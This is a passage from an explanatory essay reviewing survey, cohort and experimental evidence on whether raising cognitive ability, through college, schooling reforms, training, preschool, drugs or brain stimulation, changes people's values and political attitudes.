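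where college is 1 for people who attended and 0 for everyone else. An extra unit of IQ then changes traditionalism by b among people who stayed away and by b + d among those who went. Under pure mediation, b and d are both zero and the whole change comes from c. The invented figures below, in standard deviations, show what each idea predicts.

| | No college, IQ 100 | No college, IQ 115 | College, IQ 100 | College, IQ 115 |
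|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence acts directly | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| College is a mediator | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| College is a moderator | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The Minnesota results look most like the last row. The estimated direct effect of ability is near zero for people whose education stopped at high school, but among college students, the brighter ones changed more. Ability therefore seems to have altered attitudes only in combination with something that came with college. If it had a large effect regardless of surroundings, bright electricians and shop assistants should have become less traditional too.

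Ruth left school early and works at a mill, so she resembles the group in which intelligence made no difference. This suggests that a drug alone would not make her less traditional.

### Does the result hold up?

The British figures are hard to reconcile with the Minnesota ones. When researchers control for education in the ordinary way, the estimated effect of ability is roughly an average of its effects at each level of education. If ability had no effect on British men without degrees, its effect among graduates would have to be about −0.80 to produce an average of −0.40, even if half the men in the 1970 cohort had degrees (far fewer did). An effect that large is implausible, so ability probably did go with less conservative opinions among British people who never went to university.

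Differences between the questionnaires may explain some of the conflict. The British survey asked about public matters, such as whether law-breakers should get stiffer sentences, and the Minnesota one mostly asked about private conduct. An intelligent person may doubt that long sentences reduce crime and still think his own children should obey him. The British studies may therefore have partly measured beliefs about which policies work, while the Minnesota measure may be closer to values.

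*The clashing nature of rebelliousness* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, used a slightly larger sample of 3,330 seventeen-year-olds. More intelligent teenagers tended to have more nontraditional attitudes, but the link was much weaker than among the parents. The researchers thought that delinquent behaviour made the link look weaker than it was. Teenagers with nontraditional attitudes had lower grades, drank and took drugs more, had sex earlier and struck their teachers as more oppositional, and all of these were also more common among less intelligent teenagers.

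Invented numbers show how this could happen. Let intelligence raise nontraditional attitudes by 0.10 directly. Let it also lower delinquency by 0.25, and let delinquency raise nontraditional attitudes by 0.40. The total is

0.10 + (−0.25 × 0.40) = 0

so a survey would find nothing, although among equally well-behaved teenagers the brighter ones would be less traditional. At 17, a boy may reject his parents' rules because he has thought about them or because he wants to get drunk.

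Masking could explain why the link was missing at 17, but it does not easily explain the later results. Most teenagers grow out of delinquency, so a link hidden by it should later have appeared among people who didn't go to college as well. It did not, though masking could still explain this if their delinquency lasted longer.

A more serious difficulty is that people choose whether to go to college. Most very able 17-year-olds in a place like Minnesota presumably go. Those who don't may have a family farm to run, a baby on the way or a church they don't want to leave. If so, the bright people who skip college will be unusually attached to tradition, which could cancel out any tendency of intelligence to weaken that attachment. Petrova also notes that people who skip college often marry and have children younger, which may make them more conventional. And abler students may attend more demanding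 colleges with a more progressive culture, so "college" may not be the same experience for everyone who went.

Two British studies of university reach different conclusions about how much this choice matters. Scott (2022), in *Does university make you more liberal?*, used the 1970 cohort to compare people's values before and after they graduated. A degree lowered authoritarianism by about 0.3 standard deviations and racial prejudice by about 0.15. This comparison removes any influence that stays constant through a person's life, such as having had strict parents, but not one that grows over time. If intelligent people would have become less authoritarian in their twenties anyway, that change would be wrongly attributed to university. Scott tested for this by weighting the sample so that graduates and non-graduates had similar childhood ability and earlier attitudes, and got broadly similar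 results.

When Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, compared graduates with their siblings, the apparent effect of a degree on cultural attitudes shrank by at least 70%. She concludes that universities mostly attract people whose upbringing had already made them liberal. However, she studied attitudes to gender roles and the environment, while Scott found his largest effect on authoritarianism. Students may also change their siblings' minds, which would make university look less influential than it was.

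Neither study shows whether brighter students changed more. They cast doubt on c, the average effect of college, but the Minnesota finding depends mainly on d. Prior liberalism can't explain the Minnesota pattern either, because the future students began slightly on the traditional side.

### What might college supply?

Colleges try to teach students to question dogma and consider other points of view. Isen and colleagues favour the idea that intelligent students are more likely to absorb these lessons because they follow the material more closely. In support, they argue that intelligent people tend to resist peer pressure, so if friends were responsible, the brightest students should have changed least.

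If what students are taught changes their values, their subject should matter too. Scott cites earlier work on the 1970 cohort in which humanities and social science graduates were the most liberal. Broćić and Miles (2021), in *College and the "Culture War"*, found that the effects of studying the humanities, arts or social sciences also depended on the politics of a student's parents. These subjects had no significant effect on moral progressivism or concern for social order among students with conservative parents, or on moral relativism among students with liberal parents. So students don't simply adopt their professors' morality, though dividing the sample by parents' politics left small groups in which the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

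Intelligent students may simply be quicker to notice which opinions carry prestige. People at American universities admire those who argue for social change, and a perceptive student may adjust what she says without her values changing. Such opinions would probably fade once she left. In Scott's estimates, values changed quickly around university and then stayed fairly stable up to age 42. But graduates often spend their working lives among other graduates, so the same opinions may remain useful to them.

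Finally, ability may lead people into different social circles. Intelligent students get into selective colleges, stay longer, move to cities and marry other graduates. The argument about peer pressure doesn't rule this out, because someone who resists pressure may still change after ten years of friendship with people unlike her parents. Scott cites a study of American students who became more right-wing on economics at colleges with many affluent students, which the researchers attributed to the norms of the people around them.

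Economic opinions are hard to explain if professors simply make bright students left-wing. The psychologists Gary Lewis and Timothy Bates studied the same two British cohorts in *Higher levels of childhood intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism in adulthood*. According to *Does intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism?*, a conference abstract of the work, children one standard deviation higher in intelligence were 0.20 standard deviations more economically conservative as adults in one cohort and 0.26 in the other. Education and social class explained part of this link, which the researchers attribute to self-interest. Scott likewise found that a degree made people more economically right-wing, by 0.15 to 0.35 standard deviations depending on the method.

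The explanations lead to different predictions about a traditional society, such as a country where universities teach sacred law and the most admired people are devout. The table adds the idea that reasoning by itself weakens tradition, and lists what each explanation predicts would happen to Ruth if she lived there, took the drug and kept her job.

| Explanation | Brighter students in that country | Ruth, still at the mill |
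|---|---|---|
| They absorb lessons better | Become more devout | Changes little, unless she attends religious classes |
| They notice prestigious opinions sooner | Become more devout, until the elite changes its mind | Moves towards the views of people she looks up to |
| They enter different circles | Depends on whom they meet | Changes little |
| Reasoning itself weakens tradition | Become less devout | Becomes less traditional |

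No study here has tested bright students in such a country. The nearest evidence is a comparison of many countries, cited by Scott, in which education went with greater tolerance, but the size of the effect depended on the strength of the country's liberal-democratic tradition. That fits the explanations based on lessons, prestige and company better than it fits the last row. It suggests that enhancement in a traditional society might make some people better and more committed defenders of tradition.

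### When governments lengthen schooling

When a government raises the school-leaving age, some children have to stay on who would have left if they had been born slightly earlier. People cannot choose when they are born, so these reforms help researchers separate the effect of schooling from differences that may already exist between people who choose to study longer and those who don't. Researchers divide the change in an outcome by the change in average schooling to estimate the effect of one extra year. Suppose a reform adds only a third of a year to average schooling, because many pupils would have stayed anyway. If religious affiliation falls by 1.3 percentage points, the estimated effect of a full year is a fall of about 4 points.

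Such reforms raise intelligence scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants, drawn from studies of reforms and two other kinds of study, and found a gain of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year of education. The gain appeared in every broad kind of ability and lasted into old age. In one of the reforms, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling during the 1960s, at different times in different places. Each extra year raised men's scores at military enlistment by about 3.7 points. Schooling is therefore the best-supported form of cognitive enhancement, and laws have given millions of people more of it.

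Schooling also seems to make people less religious. In *The Effect of Education on Religion*, Hungerman used Canadian schooling laws and found that an extra year of school made people 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion. In *Compulsory schooling laws and formation of beliefs*, Mocan and Pogorelova (2017) studied reforms in 14 European countries, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and found that people who had to stay at school longer were less religious, attended fewer services and prayed less. A 2014 version of their paper reported that schooling also weakened belief in horoscopes and lucky charms. The Economist (2014) reported that superstitious practices fell by 11 percentage points for each extra year.

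The effects of schooling on political views vary across studies. In studies that Scott reviews, longer schooling made Europeans less hostile to immigrants and more liberal about sexuality, and made Americans more economically right-wing. In Britain it made people more likely to vote Conservative, apparently because they earned more. A Norwegian study found no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

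The difficulty for the question about enhancement is that an extra year at school changes far more than ability:

effect of a year = (IQ gain × effect of IQ) + effect of everything else

A girl who stays at school until 16 gets a higher IQ score, but she also gets another year of science lessons, teachers who may not share her parents' faith, and perhaps a job in an office instead of on a farm. Studies of the reforms measure the total change in values and the gain in IQ, but they cannot show how much of the change in values came from students' greater ability and how much from what they were taught, the people they met or the work they went on to do.

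The survey correlations put a rough limit on how much of the fall in religious affiliation ability could explain. If 85% of Canadians would otherwise have identified with a religion, a fall of 4 percentage points is a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations. A gain of 5 IQ points is a third of a standard deviation, and the strongest survey estimate of the link with religious belief was −0.26. Even if that correlation is entirely causal, the gain in ability would produce a shift of only 0.33 × 0.26 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations, a little over half of the effect. With a gain of 1 point and the weaker estimate of −0.12, ability would explain about 5%. The limit is rough because belief and affiliation are not the same thing, but something besides ability probably caused much of the fall.

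The same arithmetic limits what can be concluded from the Norwegian result. A gain of 3.7 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the correlation of −0.20 between ability and social conservatism were causal, that gain would lower social conservatism by only 0.05 standard deviations, which a study of one country could easily miss.

The reforms also provide little evidence about gifted people. They affected children who would have left school as soon as the law allowed, and those children gained a year of secondary school rather than a degree. This makes them a fair comparison for Ruth and means that leaving before college does not permanently fix a person's values.

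Researchers might make progress by comparing reforms. If increased ability caused the decline in religion, the decline should have been largest where test scores rose most. If instruction caused it, the decline should depend on what the schools taught, and should be smaller where the extra year included a lot of religious education.

### The twentieth-century rise in scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. At that rate, a population's average rises by about 30 points in a century, which is roughly what Ruth gains.

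The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn thought people had learned to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases because modern schools and jobs demanded it. He did not think they had become more intelligent in every sense. He recalled asking his father how he would feel if he woke up with black skin. His father thought the question was stupid, because that had never happened to anyone.

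In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this change helped to reduce violence and extend rights to women, racial minorities and gay people. Someone who takes hypotheticals seriously can imagine having a rule applied to them, and may then find it harder to claim that their own interests count for more just because they are theirs. Pinker called the result a moral Flynn effect and presented it as one of several causes of moral progress.

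The rise in scores seems much too small to account for most of the change in attitudes. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94% in 2021. On a bell curve, that is a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations. Scores would have risen by about 19 points in that time, or 1.3 standard deviations. Multiplying that rise by the survey correlation of 0.20 gives a shift in attitudes of 0.25 standard deviations. Even the correlation of 0.40 found for men in the 1970 British cohort gives only 0.5, about 15% of the total.

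Pinker could answer that moral arguments spread. Once a few people have worked out what is wrong with a law against interracial marriage and explained it well, their neighbours can follow the argument even if they couldn't have invented it. Comparing individuals within one society would then underestimate the effect of improving everyone's reasoning. This is plausible, but it means the change depends on public debate as well as ability, and Ruth would change much less if she were the only person in town to take the drug.

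It is also hard to tell whether higher scores changed attitudes or whether both had the same causes. People in rich countries stayed in school several years longer at the end of the century than at the beginning. If each extra year adds 1 to 5 points, six extra years would raise scores by 6 to 30 points. Schooling might therefore explain a large part of the Flynn effect, and what it taught might also have changed attitudes. Television, travel and smaller families may also have helped to raise scores and change attitudes.

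The rise in test scores matches the timing of changes in values only loosely. Scores were already rising in several countries during the decades that included two world wars and the Holocaust. In Norway, military conscripts' scores stopped rising with men born in the mid-1970s and then fell, but Norwegians kept becoming more accepting of gay people, and same-sex couples gained the right to marry in 2009.

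## Experiments that alter thinking and then measure values

Experiments avoid the main weakness of surveys and cohort studies because researchers assign the intervention at random. If the groups' values then differ by more than chance would explain, the intervention caused the difference. It is harder to tell which part was responsible. A reasoning course may improve people's cognitive ability, but it may also teach them opinions, cheer them up or give them somebody to talk to every week.

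Researchers can check these results by comparing the change in values with the gain in ability. In surveys, most correlations between ability and values are below 0.3, so a gain of half a standard deviation in ability should shift a value by less than 0.15 standard deviations. A much larger shift suggests that chance, or something other than ability, caused it.

### Prompting people to reflect

In 2012 the psychologists Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported four experiments in which prompting people to think analytically made them less religious. In one, participants spent two minutes looking at pictures of either Rodin's *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. The 31 people who saw the discus thrower averaged 62, and the 26 who saw *The Thinker* averaged 41.

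This difference of 0.59 standard deviations is far too large for better thinking to explain. The correlation between analytic thinking and religious belief is about −0.18. Even if that correlation is entirely causal, the pictures would have had to raise analytic thinking by 0.59 / 0.18 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, the equivalent of about 49 IQ points.

*Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)* (Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with 941 people at three colleges and online, using the same pictures and instructions. Those who saw *The Thinker* were 0.07 standard deviations more religious than those who didn't, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.25. The same participants showed the expected effect in a gambling experiment that usually works, so carelessness on their part doesn't explain the failure to replicate.

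The pictures probably did not make people think harder. Sanchez and colleagues cite a study of 247 people in which *The Thinker* did not improve scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short riddles with tempting wrong answers. The prompts in the other three original experiments also failed to raise scores on this test in much larger samples. The replication is therefore good evidence against the prompt, but it provides little evidence about whether real reflection weakens faith. Another team successfully replicated one of the other experiments with Turkish students, so the wider record is mixed.

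In the replication, belief was strongest at the Lutheran university, where people who saw *The Thinker* rated their belief at 87 and the others at 77. Sanchez and colleagues wondered whether reflection strengthens whatever people already believe. But two of the original experiments, which had measured belief well beforehand, showed no sign of this pattern.

A stronger prompt is to give people the riddles themselves. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Finley, Tang and Schmeichel (2015), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Individual Differences in Analytic Thinking and Religious Belief*, found that people who did well on such riddles were less religious only if they answered the riddles before the questions about religion. This suggested that the riddles had prompted people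 to examine their faith. *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries* (2025) tested the idea with a very large sample and found that answering the riddles first did not lower belief in God.

The riddles may have more effect on moral concerns. *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations* (Yilmaz and Saribay, 2017) reports two experiments using an older version of the moral foundations questionnaire. In the first, 200 people did three riddles before the questionnaire and 196 did them afterwards. In both experiments, people who had been prompted to think gave more importance to care and fairness, whether they were on the political left or right. Yilmaz and Saribay had also expected loyalty, authority and purity to become less important, but these did not change.

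Yilmaz and Saribay checked whether the riddles made people think more carefully. They gave 141 other people three problems in which a stereotype suggests one answer and the statistics suggest another. Those who did the riddles first solved 1.4 of the three problems on average, and the others solved 0.9. The two groups did about equally well on similar problems without a conflict. So the riddles seem to have made people more careful for a few minutes without making them more able.

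Answering habits don't easily explain the result either. People agree with statements more readily when they are not thinking hard, and the questionnaire has no reversed statements, so extra thought should have lowered every score. Attention is a more likely alternative explanation. Someone who has just fallen for a trick question may read the next page more slowly, and a statement about suffering may then seem weightier even if the reader cares no more about suffering than before.

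The result also differs from the British surveys, where people with higher ability gave less importance to care and equality. Either one of the findings is misleading, or making people think harder affects moral concerns differently from making them better at thinking. If the second explanation is right, a drug that raised Ruth's IQ without making her more reflective could have the opposite effect on her concern for others to a habit of checking her first thoughts.

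Other researchers have tried to make people think less, for example by distracting them while they answer. In one such experiment, conservatives gave less importance to loyalty, authority and purity, which might mean that maintaining those concerns takes them effort. Two later attempts did not replicate this result. In another experiment, distracted people gave more importance to both care and authority, but Yilmaz and Saribay suspect they were only more inclined to agree.

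### Training a style of thought

Long-term political attitudes seem harder to change than opinions on specific issues. *An attempt to clarify the link between cognitive style and political ideology*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reports that two standard prompts failed to make people think more analytically, and that distracting people did not significantly change their politics. After a brief training in analytic thinking, participants became more liberal on several specific issues, but their long-term political attitudes stayed the same.

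Similar experiments compared training in analytic thinking with training in holistic thinking, which focuses more on context and relationships. After the training, people read articles about political issues. Analytic training led to more liberal opinions and holistic training to more conservative ones. In one of these studies, the training affected opinions on a social issue but not on an economic one, and it did not change whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

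A change in how people apply their values explains these results better than a change in the values themselves. Suppose a man who cares about both fairness and order reads a proposal for shorter prison sentences. Analytic training might lead him to focus on whether a sentence fits the crime, while holistic training might lead him to focus on the effects on the neighbourhood. He could reach different conclusions without either value becoming more important to him in general. Holistic thinking is also no less intelligent than analytic thinking, so the opposite effects of the two kinds of training are better evidence about thinking style than about cognitive ability.

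### Teaching an argument

Some of the best evidence that thinking about a moral question can change behaviour comes from philosophy classes. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article on the topic, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

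Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity, according to UC Riverside (2020). Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that among the students who had studied meat, it also fell from 52% to 45% of spending on campus meal plans, with no sign of a rebound during the two months of data. The students did not report these purchases themselves, so a wish to please the teacher cannot have distorted the spending figures, though it may have affected their stated beliefs.

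On a bell curve, the gap between 29% and 43% is about 0.38 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.40 predicted from the surveys for social conservatism after a gain of 30 IQ points. A single class therefore shifted opinion on one question about as much as a very large enhancement might shift a broader attitude. There is no reason to think the class raised anyone's intelligence, so the shift must have come mostly from what it taught, perhaps with some influence from the other students.

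Schwitzgebel told UC Riverside that the researchers chose this topic partly because public opinion about it varies widely and people are more likely to change their minds about it than about other topics. A class on whether people owe anything to their parents might have much less effect.

It is also unclear whether the students' final values changed. A common argument against factory farming starts from the premise that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good reason, which most students presumably accepted before the class. If they had never applied this premise to the meat they ate, they learned what their existing values implied, as Ruth did when she understood inflation. But a student might also have come to care about chickens for their own sake. To find out, researchers could ask whether students would still object to a farm where the animals felt nothing, or whether they had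 become more concerned about animals in situations the class never mentioned.

Emotion is the main rival explanation for the change in behaviour. According to Scientific American, the researchers disagreed about whether the argument or the emotion was responsible. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a second trial, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, in which 730 students read and discussed the philosopher James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism. Half also watched footage of factory farms. Students' opinions changed by similar amounts with and without the footage, which suggests that it was not necessary. Meat purchases may have fallen more among those who saw it.

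The trials don't show whether more able students respond more to an argument, as they seemed to respond more to college in Minnesota. A researcher could test this by comparing the effect of the class on students with high and low reasoning scores. If the effect were larger for the high scorers, enhancement might change values by making people more responsive to the arguments they encounter, even if it didn't change the values of someone who encountered no arguments.

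### Do able people defend their side better?

Abler people may instead use their ability to protect what they already believe. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), an experiment with about 1,100 Americans. Participants interpreted a small table of invented results. In one version, 223 of 298 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 107 of 128 who did not use it. The recovery rate was lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), but someone who compared only the number of patients who got better would think the cream worked.

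People who were good with numbers did much better on this problem. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. Those who were good with numbers tended to find the right answer when it suited their politics and miss it when it didn't, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among them than among people who were bad with numbers.

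Later tests have not supported this result. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, found no clear sign that numerate people were more biased. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand got the same result in 2023 with a large, representative American sample. If the original result were reliable, enhancement might entrench political opinions, because Ruth would become better at spotting mistakes in arguments against her side but would ignore mistakes in arguments for it.

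The failed replications remove a reason to expect cleverer people to be more stubborn, but they do not show that cleverer people are open-minded. People of every ability may favour evidence for their own side about equally. Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy without changing it, and they asked about a fact rather than a value. Two people who agree that a handgun ban reduces crime may still disagree about whether safety is worth the loss of liberty.

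### Training reasoning and memory

Experiments that train ability come closer to enhancement. *Can an old dog learn (and want to experience) new tricks?* (Jackson, Hill and colleagues, 2012) tested a 16-week programme of reasoning training, crosswords and Sudoku in older adults. It took four measurements over 30 weeks of their openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas. People in the programme became more open than those on a waiting list. Openness overlaps with what Schwartz calls self-direction and stimulation, though it is not itself a value.

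Memory Key's *Cognitive training for older adults can also change a personality trait* reports that the 183 participants were between 60 and 94. Those in training learned to find patterns in series of words, letters and numbers, and practised everyday tasks such as reading a bus timetable. The puzzles became harder as each person improved. Participants recorded an average of 11.4 hours of work a week, or about 180 hours in all. Their reasoning improved, but their verbal ability and mental speed did not.

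Accounts of the study differ on whether better reasoning made people more open. University of Queensland's *Enhancing Cognition in Older Adults Also Changes Personality* says that those who improved in reasoning also became more open. Memory Key says that the gain in openness appeared to be independent of the gain in reasoning. Both could be right, because a group may improve on both measures on average even if the people who gain most in reasoning are not those who gain most in openness. If that happened here, better reasoning is unlikely to have caused the gain in openness.

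The researchers suspect that participants enjoyed intellectual challenges more as they grew confident in their reasoning. Other features of the programme may also have helped. Participants came to the laboratory every week to exchange their puzzles, and those who worked for at least ten hours had their names posted on a notice board and entered a raffle. For a retired man who lives alone, a weekly outing and some recognition might be enough to make new experiences more attractive. A better comparison group would make the same visits and get the same recognition for doing something that does not train reasoning, such as listening to music.

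A larger German study had a different result. *Long-term effects of an extensive cognitive training on personality development* (Sander, Schmiedek and colleagues, 2017) compared 204 people who trained their memory and mental speed for about an hour a day on 100 days with 86 people who did no training. About half were in their twenties or just over thirty, and the rest were between 65 and 82. Two years later, the training had made no difference to openness or to any of its parts.

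In the younger group, training also improved reasoning and memory on tasks that participants had not practised. *Younger adults show long-term effects of cognitive training on broad cognitive abilities* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, 2014) found that some of these gains lasted two years. The older group had no such broad gains. If greater ability made people more open, the younger trainees should have changed more than the older ones, but the effect of training on openness did not differ by age.

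This is still weak evidence that ability has no effect, because the gains were modest. If openness rises by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of general ability, then training that raised a young woman's ability by 0.2 standard deviations would raise her openness by only 0.04, which a study of this size could not detect.

The studies may not conflict. Jackson and colleagues last measured openness a few weeks after training, while Sander and colleagues measured it only before training and two years later. A temporary rise would have appeared in the first study and disappeared by the end of the second. The tasks in the German study also did not get harder as people improved, so participants may have had less chance to grow in confidence. Its researchers filled the training group before the control group instead of assigning everyone at random, though the groups had similar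 personalities at the start.

In one unexpected result, Sander and colleagues found that conscientiousness rose less in people who trained than in those who did not. The researchers want to see this replicated before drawing conclusions, and chance could easily explain it. They examined 13 narrow aspects of personality. If the training affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 49% (1 − 0.95¹³).

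The questionnaire included a statement about values, that people should listen to religious authorities when they make ethical decisions. The researchers left it out of the main analysis because answers to it did not fit with answers to the other openness questions. Adding it back did not change the pattern of results, but because it was one statement among many, that is weak evidence about whether training affected participants' respect for religious authority.

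Trained gains also tend to be narrow. *Training versus engagement as paths to cognitive enrichment with aging* (Stine-Morrow, Payne and colleagues, 2014) reports a later trial in which reasoning training improved reasoning but not other abilities. Ruth became better at almost every kind of thinking, so someone who gets better at completing number series has not gone through a smaller version of the same change.

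### Five years of preschool

The Abecedarian Project began much earlier in life and lasted much longer. It enrolled babies from poor families in North Carolina between 1972 and 1977. Researchers assigned families at random, and 57 children received full-day educational care, five days a week, from infancy until they started school. The 54 control children received only nutritional, medical and social support. The children who attended the programme later scored higher on cognitive tests and got more education than the controls.

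For *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018) invited participants back between the ages of 39 and 45. Seventy-eight took part, along with 252 adults from Roanoke, Virginia, who had not been in the project. They played 60 rounds of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $20 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Participants always received the offers. A computer generated these, but participants believed that each came from a different person. They knew that one round would count for real money.

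The table gives the average share of offers that people rejected, among those who saw a good number of generous offers.

| Offer to the participant | Educational programme | Project controls | Roanoke adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $8 | 65% | 62% | 37% |
| $10 (an equal split) | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| $12 | 44% | 3% | 1% |
| More than $12 | 55% | 9% | 2% |

Nearly everyone accepts an offer of more than half, but people who had been through the programme often turned it down. Luo and colleagues described their choices with a formula in which the worth of an offer of s dollars is

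U(s) = s − α × max(10 − s, 0) − β × max(s − 10, 0)

Here α is how much a person minds getting less than half, and β is how much they mind getting more. If someone with a β of 5 gets an offer of $13, it is worth 13 − 5 × 3 = −2 to them, so they will probably reject it. With a β of 1, it is worth 10, and they will probably accept. The programme group had a higher β than either other group, but their α was about the same as that of the project controls. They also rated equal offers as more pleasant than offers that favoured them.

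This looks like a difference in values, because the participants knew what each choice would lead to and gave up money for a more equal result. Ability is unlikely to explain the difference. The programme group rejected 43% of all offers above $10 and the project controls rejected 4.5%, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Even if the programme had left participants 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) ahead in middle age, ability could explain the gap only if each standard deviation of IQ shifted this preference by more than one standard deviation. That effect would be several times larger than the links usually found in surveys.

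What the children learned is a better explanation. The programme taught emotional control and cooperation as well as language and reasoning, with one teacher for every three infants. A girl who spent five years learning to share toys may dislike unequal shares at 40 because of it. *Mental Health and Social Development Effects of the Abecedarian Approach* quotes a newspaper that described the result as a possible lasting effect of preschool lessons in fair play. The participants' later lives may also have contributed, though Luo and colleagues found no link between adults' education and their choices in the games.

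Luo and colleagues suggest that the programme group rejected unequal offers because they were considering the long-term benefits of enforcing fairness. A second game, in which participants repeatedly invested money with the same partner, provides some support. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many rounds ahead participants were planning. The programme group planned further ahead than the Roanoke adults (2.45 rounds against 2.01), but not significantly further than the project controls (2.08). All three groups invested and earned similar amounts. Planning ahead also gives people little reason to reject a generous offer from a stranger they will not meet again.

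The main result comes from only 25 people from the programme and 15 project controls. The researchers consider it robust because the choices, the model and the emotional ratings all support it. But all three come from the same people playing the same game, so an unusual sample would affect them all. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond the laboratory, since someone who rejects $13 in a game may not object to an above-average salary.

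### Modafinil and methylphenidate

Drugs seem to offer the cleanest test, because they don't teach people anything about fairness. Modafinil treats sleep disorders and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, treats attention deficit disorder, but some healthy people take them to study or work. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined placebo-controlled trials in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* They found that modafinil improved test performance by an average of 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21. Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

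No published trial seems to have given either drug to healthy adults as a cognitive enhancer and then measured their basic values or moral foundations. Such a trial would need to be enormous if the drug worked only by raising ability. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations, researchers need roughly

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. The table assumes that a value moves by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability.

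| Gain in ability | Expected shift in the value | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (modafinil) | 0.024 | about 27,000 |
| 0.21 (methylphenidate) | 0.042 | about 8,900 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 2.00 (30 IQ points) | 0.40 | about 100 |

If a trial with 50 people found a clear change in values after one pill, something other than improved ability would therefore have caused it. Stimulants can make people more energetic and confident, which might lead them to rate achievement as more important until the drug wore off. To separate mood from ability, researchers could add a group that took something that lifted mood without improving thinking. They would also need to measure values again weeks later. A single dose lasts for hours, which gives a person little time to reconsider their values.

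### Electrical stimulation and politics

In a small experiment, *Alteration of Political Belief by Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, Chawke and Kanai (2016) tried to change political beliefs by stimulating the brain. For ten minutes, 20 students received a weak, randomly varying current through scalp electrodes over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and in dealing with conflicting information. Another 16 had a sham procedure in which the current stopped after 20 seconds. During the stimulation, each student watched a campaign video from either the Labour or the Conservative party.

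The researchers expected the stimulation to turn students against whichever party they saw in the video. Instead, the stimulated students gave more conservative answers after either party's video. The scores below run from 14 (most liberal) to 98 (most conservative).

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation, Labour video | 43.8 | 58.4 |
| Stimulation, Conservative video | 35.2 | 44.3 |
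| Sham, Labour video | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Sham, Conservative video | 44.3 | 44.3 |

The stimulated students who saw the Conservative video began as by far the most liberal group and ended with the same score as the sham group that saw that video. Part of their change may therefore be a return from an unusually low score to a more typical one. This explanation fits the stimulated students who saw the Labour video less well, because they ended up more conservative than any other group.

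Chawke and Kanai also suggest that the current may have added noise to brain activity and made answers more random. More random answers would move the average towards 56, the middle of the scale, and nearly all these students started on the liberal side of it. This could account for most of the shift without any real change in political belief. If so, the same current should make a group of strong conservatives look more liberal.

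The study has other weaknesses. The experimenter knew which students were getting real stimulation and might have treated them differently. Every student answered the two political questionnaires in the same order, and nobody had stimulation over a different brain area for comparison. The researchers treat the result as a reason for further research.

Even if the result were replicated, we could infer little from it about enhancement, since there is no evidence that these students became better at thinking. It would show that a physical intervention can change people's answers to political questions within minutes, without any new argument. An implant that improved reasoning might also change those answers as a side effect.

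### Does the method matter, or the ability?

Laura Cabrera asks in *How Does Enhancing Cognition Affect Human Values?* (2015) whether an effect on values would depend on the kind of intervention or on the mental ability it targets. The existing experiments cannot separate these two factors because they change both at once. The American puzzle programme trained reasoning with tasks that grew harder, while the German one trained memory and speed with tasks that did not. Either difference could explain why only the American programme raised openness.

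The evidence suggests that the method used to alter thinking matters a good deal. Some of the clearest changes in behaviour followed a class and a preschool programme that taught moral or social lessons, and the class did not rely on raising cognitive ability. The young Germans made lasting cognitive gains from tasks with no moral content, but did not become more open. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because meat purchases, splits of $20 and answers about curiosity are very different outcomes.

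A better experiment would try to improve either memory or reflection, using either a drug or training, and give everyone the same values questionnaire before, just after and a year later. If better reflection changed values whether it came from a drug or training, the ability itself would matter. If training changed values whichever ability it improved, and drugs did not, the likelier causes would be the lessons, the effort or the contact with other people. Researchers would have to match the size of the gains, since otherwise the effect of a stronger drug could be mistaken for a different kind of influence.

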